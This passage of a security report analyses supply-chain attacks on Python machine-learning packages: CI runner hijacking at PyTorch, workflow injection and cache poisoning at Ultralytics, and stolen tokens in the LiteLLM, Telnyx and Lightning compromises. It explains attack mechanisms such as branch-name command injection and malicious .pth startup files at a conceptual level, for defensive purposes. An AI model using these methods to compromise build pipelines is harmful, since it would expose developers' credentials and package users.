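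### Approval at TensorFlow, separation at PyTorch

TensorFlow began requiring approval for workflows from all fork pull requests, including those from earlier contributors. It also made the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only in workflows that ran on self-hosted runners. Praetorian judged that an attacker would now have to get a maintainer to approve a pull request with hidden malicious code, and even then could not use the token to change the repository.

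That protection depends heavily on the reviewer. Praetorian does not mention any change to the job that uploaded wheels to PyPI. If TensorFlow left that job on the same persistent machine, a read-only GitHub token would not have protected the separate PyPI token from an attacker who got past the review.

PyTorch kept some persistent machines and planned for attackers getting onto them. In the security policy it added to the repository in a change titled *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, PyTorch says it uses persistent machines for better availability and efficiency. It acknowledges that unrelated pull requests may run one after another on the same machine, and that an attacker could keep a connection open between them. PyTorch says this is why it does not rely on GitHub's store of repository secrets.

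The rules for releases are much stricter, and several of them would have blocked steps that Stawinski and Khan took:

- PyTorch builds and uploads its release files only on ephemeral machines, so a program left behind by an earlier job cannot interfere.
- Release builds start from nothing and do not use the shared cache, which rules out cache poisoning but makes them much slower.
- Upload jobs run in a GitHub deployment environment, a setting that PyTorch restricts to protected branches. A changed script on a new branch should not get the upload credentials.
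- PyTorch never stores the credentials for PyPI or for its own stable package server in GitHub, so publishing a release takes an extra manual step.
- It puts no binaries on GitHub's release pages, because anyone who can write to the repository can overwrite them.

The merge bot, which adds approved changes to the main branch, also runs only on ephemeral machines and in a restricted environment, to keep its credentials from leaking. The policy does not describe how PyTorch protects its other bots.

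In early 2024, Stawinski called PyTorch's fixes questionable. He said that requiring approval for all outside contributors was an obvious step for any public repository with self-hosted runners, but that PyTorch had chosen a layer of other controls instead. He added that he had not examined those controls closely enough to give an opinion on them.

The policy, which PyTorch wrote later, seems to contradict him, because it says the project requires approval for pull requests from "non-member contributors". PyTorch may have tightened the setting in the meantime, or the policy may describe GitHub's default loosely. The *SECURITY.md* file in the later version 2.6.0 has the same wording, so it doesn't settle the question.

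Even under the stricter reading, a patient attacker could get around the approval requirement. PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access to the repository to keep the number of approvals down, and people with write access don't need approval to run workflows. The attacker would first have to build up a record of useful work, which takes far longer than correcting a typo.

For people who install PyTorch, separating releases from testing is probably the more valuable protection, because it should still hold after a reviewer makes a mistake. But requiring approval for all outsiders takes little effort and keeps strangers off the test machines. The two measures work well together, so PyTorch's good release rules are no reason to reject Stawinski's advice. A written policy also cannot guarantee that every workflow follows it, and PyTorch had more than 70 workflows when the researchers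 examined it.

### Later findings and GitHub's new defaults

The technique apparently still worked two years later. *GitHub Actions as an Attacker's Playground* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes a 2025 case in which researchers left a program on one of NVIDIA's self-hosted runners and captured a GITHUB_TOKEN when the next workflow ran. The token could not publish packages, but the machine was an Amazon cloud server with its own cloud permissions and a connection to internal services, so restricting the token would not have been enough to contain an attacker. The post does not name the researchers or the repository, so the case is weak evidence about NVIDIA's machine learning libraries in particular.

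GitHub has tightened many of its defaults since the first of these attacks, but several of the changes address different attacks. Houwing records that in February 2023 GitHub made the default token read-only, but only for new organisations and repositories. The change did not automatically apply to PyTorch and TensorFlow, which were years older, and both still had jobs with write access that summer.

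Many of the newer changes concern pull_request_target, a trigger that can run a workflow with access to secrets when an outsider opens a pull request. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard repository download tool that blocks common ways of fetching a fork's code in these workflows. GitHub also no longer lets a workflow change the main branch's cache if people without write permission can start it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). The largest change blocks the trigger in all public repositories unless a project explicitly allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). GitHub scheduled it for 2 December, a month later than first planned.

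None of these three measures would have stopped the attacks on PyTorch and TensorFlow. Both attacks used the ordinary pull_request trigger and relied on getting secrets from the build machine later. In May 2026, GitHub's default approval rule for that trigger still applied only to first-time contributors.

Other changes are more useful against a hijacked runner, although most of them require a project to act:

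- In June, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that let administrators decide who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. A project can now give a regular contributor write access without also letting that person run workflows, which would address the weakness in PyTorch's approach. GitHub has since moved these rules from preview to general availability.
- Since July, GitHub (2026) has automatically held workflow runs in public repositories that it considers potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them. This needs no configuration. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) points out that GitHub has not disclosed what it looks for or how often it expects false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have caught a draft pull request like the one at PyTorch.
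- In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) announced secrets that a project can tie to a particular branch, environment or workflow. With the right settings, these could have kept the bots' tokens from the researchers' altered branch. GitHub aimed for a public preview within three to six months.

GitHub also corrected how branch checks work in deployment environments, which PyTorch uses to protect its upload jobs. Under GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the check for a pull request now applies to the version of the code that the workflow is running instead of the branch the pull request came from. This makes it harder for a pull request to gain access to an environment's secrets by mistake.

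The March roadmap also included a firewall that would limit where a build can send data, even if an attacker had full control of the machine. The firewall was planned for GitHub-hosted runners, so projects that test on their own GPU machines would still have to restrict network access themselves.

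## Workflow injection and cache poisoning: the Ultralytics releases

A project that runs every job on a fresh machine from GitHub is safe from the method that Stawinski and Khan used on PyTorch, but two common faults may still let outsiders into its releases. The first is workflow injection, in which a workflow inserts text that an outsider wrote, such as a pull request title, into a command, and the machine executes part of that text. The second is a build cache that release jobs share with jobs handling outsiders' work, which makes cache poisoning possible. In December 2024, an attacker combined the two to publish malicious versions of the image-recognition package Ultralytics, then published more with a stolen upload token.

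### When text becomes a command

Workflows contain short scripts, which can include placeholders for details such as a branch name or the text of a comment. GitHub fills in each placeholder before passing the script to the shell, the program that executes it. The inserted text is then part of the script, so if a placeholder inserts a pull request title that contains a valid command, the shell executes that command. Woodruff (2025), in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, points out that quotation marks around the placeholder don't help, because the attacker's text can close them. The usual remedy is to store the text in an environment variable and refer to that variable in the script. The shell then parses the script before looking up the text, so it treats the text as data.

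The damage an injection can do depends on the workflow's trigger. Injection gains an outsider very little under the ordinary pull_request trigger, because the run has few privileges and outsiders can often run code anyway by changing the project's tests. A run under pull_request_target has the project's own token and secrets and, as GitHub explains, access to the main branch's cache. Some jobs need these privileges, for example to produce a test report that depends on a private package server.

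Under this trigger, an outsider can attack a workflow that never uses their code if it inserts the branch name into a command, because the outsider chooses that name. A maintainer who checks only whether the workflow runs code from the fork will miss this vulnerability.

### How an unimportant job can alter a release

Each entry in a build cache has a name, usually calculated from the project's list of dependencies. A later job that looks for the same name unpacks the stored files.

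GitHub separates these entries by branch. Every branch can read what a job on the main branch has stored, but an ordinary pull request from a fork can store files only in its own space. According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, this separation keeps outsiders' test runs from contaminating builds of the main branch. The exception, until June 2026, was runs under pull_request_target, which counted as runs on the main branch and so could write to the cache that release jobs read.

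Adnan Khan had drawn attention to this seven months before the Ultralytics attack. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) describes building a tool to find dangerous workflows and at first dismissing some of its results as false alarms. These workflows ran outsiders' code under pull_request_target, but their maintainers had removed the secrets and made the token read-only. Khan then realised that GitHub gave every job a separate credential for the cache, whatever permissions the maintainers had set. With that credential, code in a locked-down job could store a file under the name that a release job would look for.

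The release job would then unpack whatever it found in the cache. GitHub's caching tool did not check whether an archive contained only files from the folder the project meant to cache, so a poisoned entry could overwrite other files in the job's working directory, including build instructions. Khan used the method to show that an outsider could reach the credentials for deploying angular.dev, the website of the web framework Angular. Mozilla paid $3,000 for a similar finding about its developer documentation.

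The cache credential also stayed valid for six hours, even if the job ended sooner. When Khan reported this, GitHub replied that it was not a significant security risk, because an attacker would have to steal the credential first and could misuse it anyway. Khan accepted that the attack crossed no formal boundary but argued that the extra hours made it more likely to succeed and less likely to attract attention. GitHub later changed this, and in January 2025 Khan noted that nobody could write to the cache after a job had finished. An attacker could still poison the cache, but only while the job was running.

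### A fault that came back after ten days

Ultralytics automates much of the upkeep of its repository with a reusable component called ultralytics/actions. On 14 August 2024, Ultralytics (2024) disclosed in an advisory, based on a report from Khan, that the component inserted branch names into a script. The flaw, which Ultralytics rated critical, let anyone run commands in a project that used the component under pull_request_target. The attacker only had to open a draft pull request from a branch with a crafted name, and no maintainer had to do anything.

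The developers released a fix the same day. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), they reintroduced the vulnerability on 24 August in version 0.0.24 of the component. The new fault was in a step that fetched the latest version of a branch, and the script again contained the branch's name. Ultralytics' main repository used the component in a formatting workflow that ran under pull_request_target. The fault remained there for more than three months, while a public advisory described the same mistake in the same component.

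### Four releases in three days

The times below come from PyPI's audit log and Snyk's timeline. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reproduces the audit log for the first two versions.

| Version | Uploaded to PyPI (UTC) | Removed (UTC) | Time available | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Ultralytics' own workflow, with a poisoned cache |
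| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 | 1 h | Ultralytics' own workflow, with a poisoned cache |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Direct upload with an old API token |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Direct upload with an old API token |

The last two overlapped, so PyPI offered at least one malicious version for just under 22 hours in total.

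Snyk traces the first experiments to the evening of 3 December, when a GitHub account submitted a pull request containing a script to steal tokens. The next day another account, openimbot, opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained a command. Snyk says they were opened at 19:33 and 19:57, while GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* places the events of the first pull request between 19:57 and 20:32. In both accounts, the attacker went from a pull request to a malicious release in less than an hour and a half.

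The command in the branch name downloaded a script that searched the build machine's memory for the cache credential. The attacker deleted the script, but GitGuardian, which scans GitHub for leaked secrets, had kept a copy. The copy matched the demonstration code Khan had published in May. Woodruff lists three other credentials the attacker took: the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, a stored access token for Ultralytics' bot account, and an API token for PyPI. The project had moved to trusted publishing and no longer used the PyPI token, but nobody had revoked it.

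The attacker then poisoned the cache of Python packages that the release workflow used, but still had to trigger a release. Ultralytics' workflow could publish after any push to the repository by Glenn Jocher, the founder and chief executive. The bot account removed that restriction, and a push from the same account started the release of 8.3.41. Woodruff presumes that the attacker was controlling the bot with stolen credentials. The workflow checked out clean source code, added the malicious code from the cache during the build, and uploaded the result to PyPI under the project's real name.

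Ultralytics removed 8.3.41 the next morning, and three and a half hours later its workflow published 8.3.42. Snyk records that Jocher's account started this release. If Jocher meant it as a clean replacement, the team had not realised that the problem was in the build. Anyone who inspected the source on GitHub would have found nothing wrong, but a new build from it produced another malicious package. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that Jocher then identified a code injection in the deployment workflow and that Ultralytics stopped automatic releases. Ultralytics also blocked the openimbot account. Versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, released over the next two days, were clean.

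But the old PyPI token still worked. About 36 hours after 8.3.42 disappeared, the attacker used it to upload 8.3.45 without going through GitHub, then followed with 8.3.46. Khan announced at about 04:00 that both were malicious, yet they stayed on PyPI for another six hours. The new uploads made some early security advice out of date, since Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* had told readers that versions after 8.3.42 were safe. The official Python advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), is more cautious and lists everything from 8.3.41 to 8.3.46 as affected, including the two clean versions.

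### The miner and the people who noticed it

The first two malicious versions installed XMRig, a program that uses a computer's processor to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. The miner started when a program created one of the package's YOLO models, the image-recognition models people install Ultralytics to use. The malicious code worked on ordinary Linux machines and on Macs with Apple's own chips, and it deleted the miner's file after starting it.

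Mining uses so much processor time that people soon noticed. Google Colab, which runs Python notebooks on Google's machines, automatically checks for mining and began blocking the accounts of people who had merely used Ultralytics. At 23:46, less than three hours after the release, one of them reported being blocked for cryptocurrency mining. At 05:34, a developer called metrizable reported that the package on PyPI differed from the source on GitHub. A minute later, someone complained about mining to the developers of an Ultralytics-dependent add-on for the image-generation tool ComfyUI. At 07:50, another user reported that their processor was running at 100 percent.

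Of these reports, only metrizable's came from a method that would also have exposed a quiet attack. A program that copied a few keys and then stopped would not have slowed anyone's computer or triggered Colab's checks.

Some users also suspected the models because security scanners on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had flagged several of them. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, an analysis for the AI security company HiddenLayer, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) concluded that these were false alarms. The scanners had flagged a legitimate function call in the model files, and the attacker had changed only the package's Python code.

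Version 8.3.45 was more dangerous than the first two in one respect, because its code ran as soon as a program imported the package and sent the machine's environment variables and a list of files in the current folder to a website that records incoming requests. Schulz and colleagues believe the attacker used it to survey the machines before releasing 8.3.46, which dropped the data collection and installed a miner on Linux. Because 8.3.45 could collect passwords and access tokens, Woodruff's description of the attack as "relatively harmless and noisy" understates the danger of that version. Schulz and colleagues read the collected data using addresses they found in the package, and anyone else who examined the code could have done the same.

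### How many victims?

These records are also the best evidence of how far the attack spread. The attacker used the free version of the website, which kept only the first 100 requests to each address, and set up one address for Linux and one for macOS. The Linux record filled in 43 seconds and the macOS record in 70. Each import sent two requests, so each record covers about 50 imports, or one every 0.86 seconds on Linux.

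Most of these runs were automated. Schulz and colleagues traced 44 of the 50 Linux runs to GitHub Actions, four to Amazon's machine learning service SageMaker and two to Colab. They traced all the macOS runs to GitHub Actions. The Linux requests came from 24 internet addresses and the macOS requests from 10. Four macOS requests were missing from the record, and Schulz and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have deleted them to hide earlier tests.

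If runs had continued at the initial rate, about 3,200 would have occurred on Linux in the 45 minutes before 8.3.46 replaced 8.3.45 as the newest version. That would be a poor estimate of the number of victims, because one project can start dozens of test jobs at once, and Schulz and colleagues warn against assuming that the rate held. A miner on one of GitHub's machines also stops when the job ends, although any stolen credentials may remain useful.

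No comparable record exists for 8.3.41, which was available the longest and probably mined cryptocurrency on many people's own computers. Wiz found Ultralytics in 10 percent of the cloud environments it examined, but that figure covers every version of the package. The data show that a malicious release can reach dozens of automated builds within two minutes of its upload, but the total number of victims is unknown.

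### How investigators told the two rounds apart

Ultralytics' use of trusted publishing gave investigators better evidence than they would have had a few months earlier. Its workflow had begun to produce attestations, signed statements of which workflow published a file, and to register them in a public log run by the open-source project Sigstore. PyPI had introduced support for attestations only in November.

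PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains how attestations narrowed the search. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations from Ultralytics' own workflow, so nobody had uploaded them with a stolen API token. The malicious code must have been in the repository or entered during the build. The attestations also identified the exact source version and the time of signing. That source was clean, so the code had entered during the build, and Khan traced the problem to the cache.

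Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations, and no activity in the repository matched their release times. Investigators concluded that someone had uploaded them directly with an API token. Missing attestations alone would not have proved this, since a project can stop producing them, but a release with no matching workflow run has few other explanations. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations let responders audit what had happened, including while the attack was under way.

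*GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) incorrectly states that the workflow uploaded the first two versions with a stored token, which conflicts with PyPI's and Woodruff's analyses.

### The dispute over provenance signing

Jocher wrote in the subsequent security advisory that the attack appeared to be sophisticated and to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff, then an engineering director at the security company Trail of Bits, publicly disagreed. According to Gooding, he replied that the workflow had produced valid attestations and that PyPI had verified them correctly. He also rejected the word "sophisticated", because the attacker had used a ready-made script and a kind of injection that researchers had documented since at least 2021. PyPI also stated that the attack had not exploited a security flaw in PyPI.

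Woodruff was defending PyPI's attestation system, which his own company, Trail of Bits, had helped to build. But anyone could check the signed records, and they support his account. The attestations for the first two versions correctly identified Ultralytics' workflow as the publisher of the files. The last two versions had no attestations, and PyPI did not require any, so the attacker had no attestation check to bypass.

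Jocher's complaint makes more sense from a user's point of view. Someone who had checked the signature on 8.3.41 would have found it valid and installed a miner. Khan had warned of this in May, pointing out that a signature ties a file to a build but users cannot inspect the cache the build relied on. This seriously limits what people can learn from a signature, but the limit was already public, and the attacker could exploit it without breaking anything.

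Woodruff blamed the attack largely on poor security practices in Ultralytics' repository. That is fair, because the injection fault was repeated and the token remained active after the first round. Khan was "shocked" that Ultralytics had not replaced every credential immediately. GitHub also deserves some of the blame, because it gave a cache credential to jobs that outsiders could influence and had dismissed a warning about how long that credential lasted.

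### What Ultralytics and PyPI changed

Jocher promised a full security audit and additional safeguards, SC Media reported. Ultralytics split its publishing workflow into separate jobs to check, build, publish and send notifications, according to the release notes for version 8.3.48. The workflow also now installs Python packages without a cache, and other workflows regularly delete old cache entries.

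These changes address different parts of the attack. PyPI's *Security Model* recommends that a publishing job only collect the finished files from a separate build job and upload them. This keeps the upload credential away from the many tools that a build uses. Separating the jobs would not have stopped the first round by itself, because the publishing job would have uploaded whatever the poisoned build produced. Avoiding the cache closes that route, and PyTorch bans cached release builds for the same reason. Neither change would have stopped the second round, where the only remedy was to revoke the old token.

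One of two changes PyPI considered making itself was to revoke API tokens that a project had stopped using after its move to trusted publishing. Gooding (2024) explains in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* that this is difficult because some build services do not support trusted publishing, so a project may legitimately use both methods. Developers therefore discussed revoking a token only if it had been idle for some time while the project kept publishing through trusted publishing.

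Seth Larson, the Python Software Foundation's security developer-in-residence, made the other proposal in *Warning or error for Trusted Publisher users* (sethmlarson, 2024). A project can run its release job in a GitHub deployment environment, but PyPI does not require that environment unless the project also registers it with PyPI. Maintainers may not realise they have to do both. Larson suggested a warning, and within days a contributor had started work on an email that PyPI would send once per release. PyPI said the missing check had made no difference to the Ultralytics attack.

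### What GitHub changed

GitHub did not address the underlying design until December 2025, when it began taking pull_request_target workflows only from a project's main branch. GitHub explained that attackers had been aiming pull requests at old branches that still contained vulnerable workflows maintainers thought they had fixed. The change would not have helped Ultralytics, because its current workflow was vulnerable.

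The same faults remained common. In May 2026, Nesbitt scanned Python projects with zizmor, a tool by Woodruff that searches workflow files for known mistakes. Of about 152,000 repositories with workflows, some 21,000 inserted values into scripts in a way that could allow injection. In 1,396 of these, an outsider could control the inserted text, and ten of those also had an easily accessible trigger, a token that could write to the repository and a stored PyPI credential. Another 1,348 repositories had a dangerous trigger and a release job that used a cache open to less trusted jobs. These figures are upper limits, since zizmor cannot detect protections configured on GitHub's website.

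Attackers were also exploiting these faults. In April 2026, someone published a malicious version of the package elementary-data ten minutes after posting a comment that the project's workflow ran as a command. In Nesbitt's data, Zizmor had flagged the responsible line three weeks earlier. Nesbitt also attributes the malicious May releases of guardrails-ai and mistralai, the Python library for the AI company Mistral's models, to a poisoned cache. He says the planted code took the short-lived credential that trusted publishing relies on. He adds that the route is less certain for mistralai because it still had a stored token.

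In June 2026, after an attack on the TanStack JavaScript libraries, GitHub limited which jobs can write to the main branch's cache. Jobs started by a push or a schedule still can. The change came more than two years after Khan described the problem and 18 months after the Ultralytics attack. It would have blocked the method the attacker used to poison the cache in the first round at Ultralytics. The attacker would still have had the bot's access token and the old PyPI token, and the PyPI token alone was enough to publish a malicious release.

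GitHub's stricter download tool, released the same month, would not have stopped the injection, because the malicious command was in the branch name, not in code that the tool downloaded. GitHub acknowledges that the tool does not cover code that a workflow fetches by other means, or workflows that start when someone posts a comment. Blocking the trigger by default goes further, but a project that depends on the trigger, as Ultralytics did for its formatting workflow, can allow it again. Its maintainers still have to keep outsiders' text out of their scripts.

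## Stolen publishing credentials and attacks that spread between projects

The attacker who returned to Ultralytics used an old upload token, which allowed publishing under the project's real name without changing its source code or build. Attackers took over LiteLLM this way in March 2026 and may well have done the same to Microsoft's agent-framework in November.

Users get very little warning. They install the package by its correct name, the project is genuine, and the source code on GitHub is clean. Reviewing pull requests doesn't help, because the attacker never has to submit one. PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, but this protects account logins and doesn't stop an attacker with a stolen API token, which works without a login so that automated builds can use it.

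### How one theft leads to the next

An attacker can use a stolen upload token to steal more tokens. The attacker publishes a malicious version of one package, which sends back the credentials on the machines that install it. A few of those machines belong to maintainers of other packages, or build those packages automatically. The attacker uses their tokens to publish malicious versions of those packages and steal more tokens from their users. According to PyPI, the cycle continues as long as it keeps producing credentials.

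Such an attack tends to spread if each malicious release, before someone removes it, yields more than one new publishing token on average, and it eventually dies out if the average is lower. Most infected laptops yield no tokens, because most people who install a package don't publish any. Build machines yield many more, because some of them exist to publish software, and a single token may cover every package an account owns.

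### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attacks of March 2026 began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities, which many projects run automatically in their build pipelines. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) dates the first theft to about three weeks before the main attack, when someone obtained an access token through a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository. The workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, which had also exposed Ultralytics to injection.

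A group known as TeamPCP used the token on 19 March. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reconstructs what followed. The attackers published a malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4, and Trivy's normal release process distributed it to several download services. They also altered Trivy's GitHub actions, the ready-made steps that other projects include in their workflows. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag (a label such as a version number), and anyone with write access can move a tag to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags of one Trivy action and all seven tags of another. Projects whose maintainers thought they had chosen a fixed version ran the attackers' code in their next build.

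That code searched the build machine's memory and common storage locations for credentials, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a domain that misspelled Aqua Security's name. If sending failed and the machine held a suitable GitHub token, the code used the token to create a public repository and put the encrypted data there for the attackers to collect.

Within a day, the attackers were spreading a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) on npm, the JavaScript registry. It stole npm tokens from infected machines, looked up which packages each token could publish, raised their version numbers slightly and published infected copies. It also fetched each package's original description so that the new version would look normal. Datadog counted 28 infected packages under one publisher's name and 16 under another's, which shows how many packages an attacker can infect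 with a single publisher's credentials.

By 22 March, the attackers were using the worm's infrastructure to distribute a script for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The script erased disks on systems that appeared to be Iranian and installed a backdoor on others. On 23 March, the attackers altered GitHub actions and editor extensions belonging to Checkmarx, another security company. The malware in one of those actions used a web domain that also appeared in the malicious LiteLLM releases the next day, which is good evidence that the same group carried out both attacks.

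*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives the company's explanation of how running Trivy as a security check led to the theft. All the steps of the pipeline ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a build service. LiteLLM stored its credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries there as environment variables, so Trivy could read the upload token even though it didn't need it. LiteLLM also hadn't pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the pipeline picked up the compromised one.

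LiteLLM's official notice, *Security Update* (2026), first suggested that someone might have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account, though it also mentioned a possible link to Trivy. The two explanations are compatible, since every API token belongs to an account. Dholakia and Jaff still called the Trivy route their current understanding, and Google's security firm Mandiant was checking it. PyPI attributes the attack to Trivy without reservation. The timing and the evidence of a common attacker support the link, so it is fairly secure even though LiteLLM has published no log of the theft itself.

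### What the two LiteLLM releases contained

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026). The LiteLLM team found that the attackers had uploaded directly to PyPI, bypassing the official workflows, and that the project's main branch contained no malicious code.

Both releases carried the same credential stealer. It collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud and database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, build secrets, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It then encrypted everything with a fresh key, encrypted that key with the attackers' public key, and sent the result to a domain that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. Only the holder of the matching private key could read the data, whereas anyone with a copy of the 2022 torchtriton program could decode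 the files it stole.

The malware also installed a background service whose name suggested system monitoring. The service regularly checked another server for programs to run, so the attackers could return to the machine later. If the malware found a usable Kubernetes token, it could start containers with full privileges on other machines in the same cluster. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed the service or the new containers.

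The compromised PyPI packages did not reach users who installed LiteLLM from its GitHub repository or ran its official Docker image, which listed exact versions of its dependencies. The LiteLLM project then compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the corresponding source code and found no differences.

### The startup file and the question of when the malware ran

The releases differed in what triggered the stealer. In 1.82.7, the attackers put it in the module for LiteLLM's proxy server, which companies run as a shared gateway to model providers. Version 1.82.8 had the same code there, plus a .pth startup file.

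Python reads these files whenever it starts. They normally list extra folders to search for modules, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import statement. An attacker therefore needs only one short line in a file that most programmers never open.

PyPI's report states that the malware in LiteLLM and Telnyx "ran on install". Datadog's analysis of the code gives a different trigger for each.

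| Release | Where the attackers put the code | When it ran |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | The proxy server module | When a program loaded that module |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | The proxy server module and a startup file | Every time Python started in that environment |
| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | The client module | When a program imported the package |

Datadog's version is more reliable because it is based on the contents of the files, although PyPI's phrase is nearly right for LiteLLM 1.82.8. Installing a wheel runs none of its code, and pip has already started by the time it unpacks the startup file, so the installation itself doesn't run the stealer. But the next Python program to start in that environment would run it, whether that is another pip command, a test suite or a code editor's Python tools. In an automated build, this usually happens within seconds. PyPI's phrase is wrong for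 LiteLLM 1.82.7 and Telnyx, and some people who installed them never ran the malicious code.

That distinction probably helped only a minority of the LiteLLM users who received a malicious version. Version 1.82.7 was the newest release for only 13 minutes, so most of them probably got 1.82.8.

An error in the startup file led to the attack's discovery. Integrity360 reports that researchers noticed the attack at 11:48 UTC, after the file had launched so many processes that their machine crashed. The stealer apparently started a new Python process, which read the same startup file and started another, and each new process did the same. Integrity360 also reports that at 12:44 the attackers flooded the public discussion on GitHub with automated comments and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it. If so, they had more than an upload token.

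### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is much more plausible. PyPI received the first of 13 user reports 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and LiteLLM's figure would put the quarantine well before that report and before the researchers' machine crashed. In its notice, LiteLLM also tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, by which time PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted the packages. Anyone who relied on LiteLLM's figure and checked only those 40 minutes of build logs would have missed most of the exposure.

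PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or roughly 13 a second, though as with torchtriton, this does not measure the number of victims. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest.

The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives larger figures of 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and its count of pipelines is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads. Cached copies and shared images could explain some of the difference, but the figure may also include pipelines that only used LiteLLM or belonged to an organisation that did. It is not a count of pipelines that the attackers are known to have stolen from.

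### Telnyx, three days later

On 27 March the attackers published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python library for a telephone and messaging service. These versions downloaded an audio file with a second program hidden in it. On Linux this program stole credentials and files. Akamai found that on Windows it installed a remote-access tool that let the attackers read files and run commands.

PyPI quarantined Telnyx 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, over an hour slower than it quarantined LiteLLM. The first report came 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 57 minutes later. PyPI had automated quarantines so that reports from a pool of trusted researchers could trigger one without waiting for an administrator, but someone still has to notice the malware and report it.

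Trivy was compromised first, then LiteLLM, then Telnyx, but the published evidence does not establish that the LiteLLM compromise led to the Telnyx one. The Telnyx malware encrypted its data with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware, which ties both to the same attackers but doesn't show where they got Telnyx's token. PyPI attributes both takeovers to the Trivy compromise, in which case the attackers may have held Telnyx's token for a week before they used it. Akamai is more cautious and writes only that they appear to have used stolen credentials again.

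If Telnyx lost its token through LiteLLM, the attack spread from one PyPI project to another in three days. If the token was stolen through Trivy, one very large theft supplied the credentials for both Telnyx and LiteLLM, and the LiteLLM releases may not have led to any further PyPI takeovers. The npm worm is better evidence that these attacks can spread without new thefts from outside, because Datadog observed it using each victim's tokens to infect that victim's packages.

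Both projects later adopted trusted publishing. LiteLLM also split its pipeline into separate environments so that a security scanner could no longer read release credentials. It released a clean version, 1.83.0, by 30 March. Attackers nevertheless compromised the release pipeline in October and published version 1.107.0, as Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues reported in *Contained* (2026).

### Lightning: an attack with few published facts

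PyTorch Lightning is a library that handles the repetitive parts of training a neural network, such as running the training loop and saving progress. On 30 April 2026 its developers announced that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 on PyPI contained malicious code that appeared to harvest credentials. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces their advisory, which they last updated on 12 May.

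The advisory does not give the times at which the two versions appeared and disappeared, or specify whether the code ran at import, at installation or whenever Python started. Users who installed the package but never imported it therefore cannot rule out a theft. The developers gave the only safe advice, which was to assume that the environment might be compromised, replace every credential that had been in it and rebuild the system from a clean state. They also recommended going back to version 2.6.1.

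The Lightning developers also did not know how the attacker had been able to publish. They revoked and replaced all the credentials connected with their release process, but this is little evidence of the cause, since it would be sensible after either a stolen upload token or an attack on the build. The advisory still described the cause as under investigation when the Python advisory database published it on 29 June. Lightning may be a case of a stolen token, like LiteLLM, or of a compromised build, like Ultralytics, but the advisory gives no evidence to favor either explanation.

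The text of the database record includes both malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, but the list of affected versions that automated scanners read includes only 2.6.3. Anyone who relies on such a scanner needs to search for 2.6.2 separately.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft's agent-framework is a toolkit for building AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do and uses other software to do it. Someone published a malicious version, 1.26.1, at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026 and a second, 1.26.2, at 21:08. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company's scanner detected each within three minutes. By 21:13, version 1.26.1 was gone and 1.26.2 was the latest release. According to Aikido, the exposure ended at roughly 21:20, about 45 minutes after it began.

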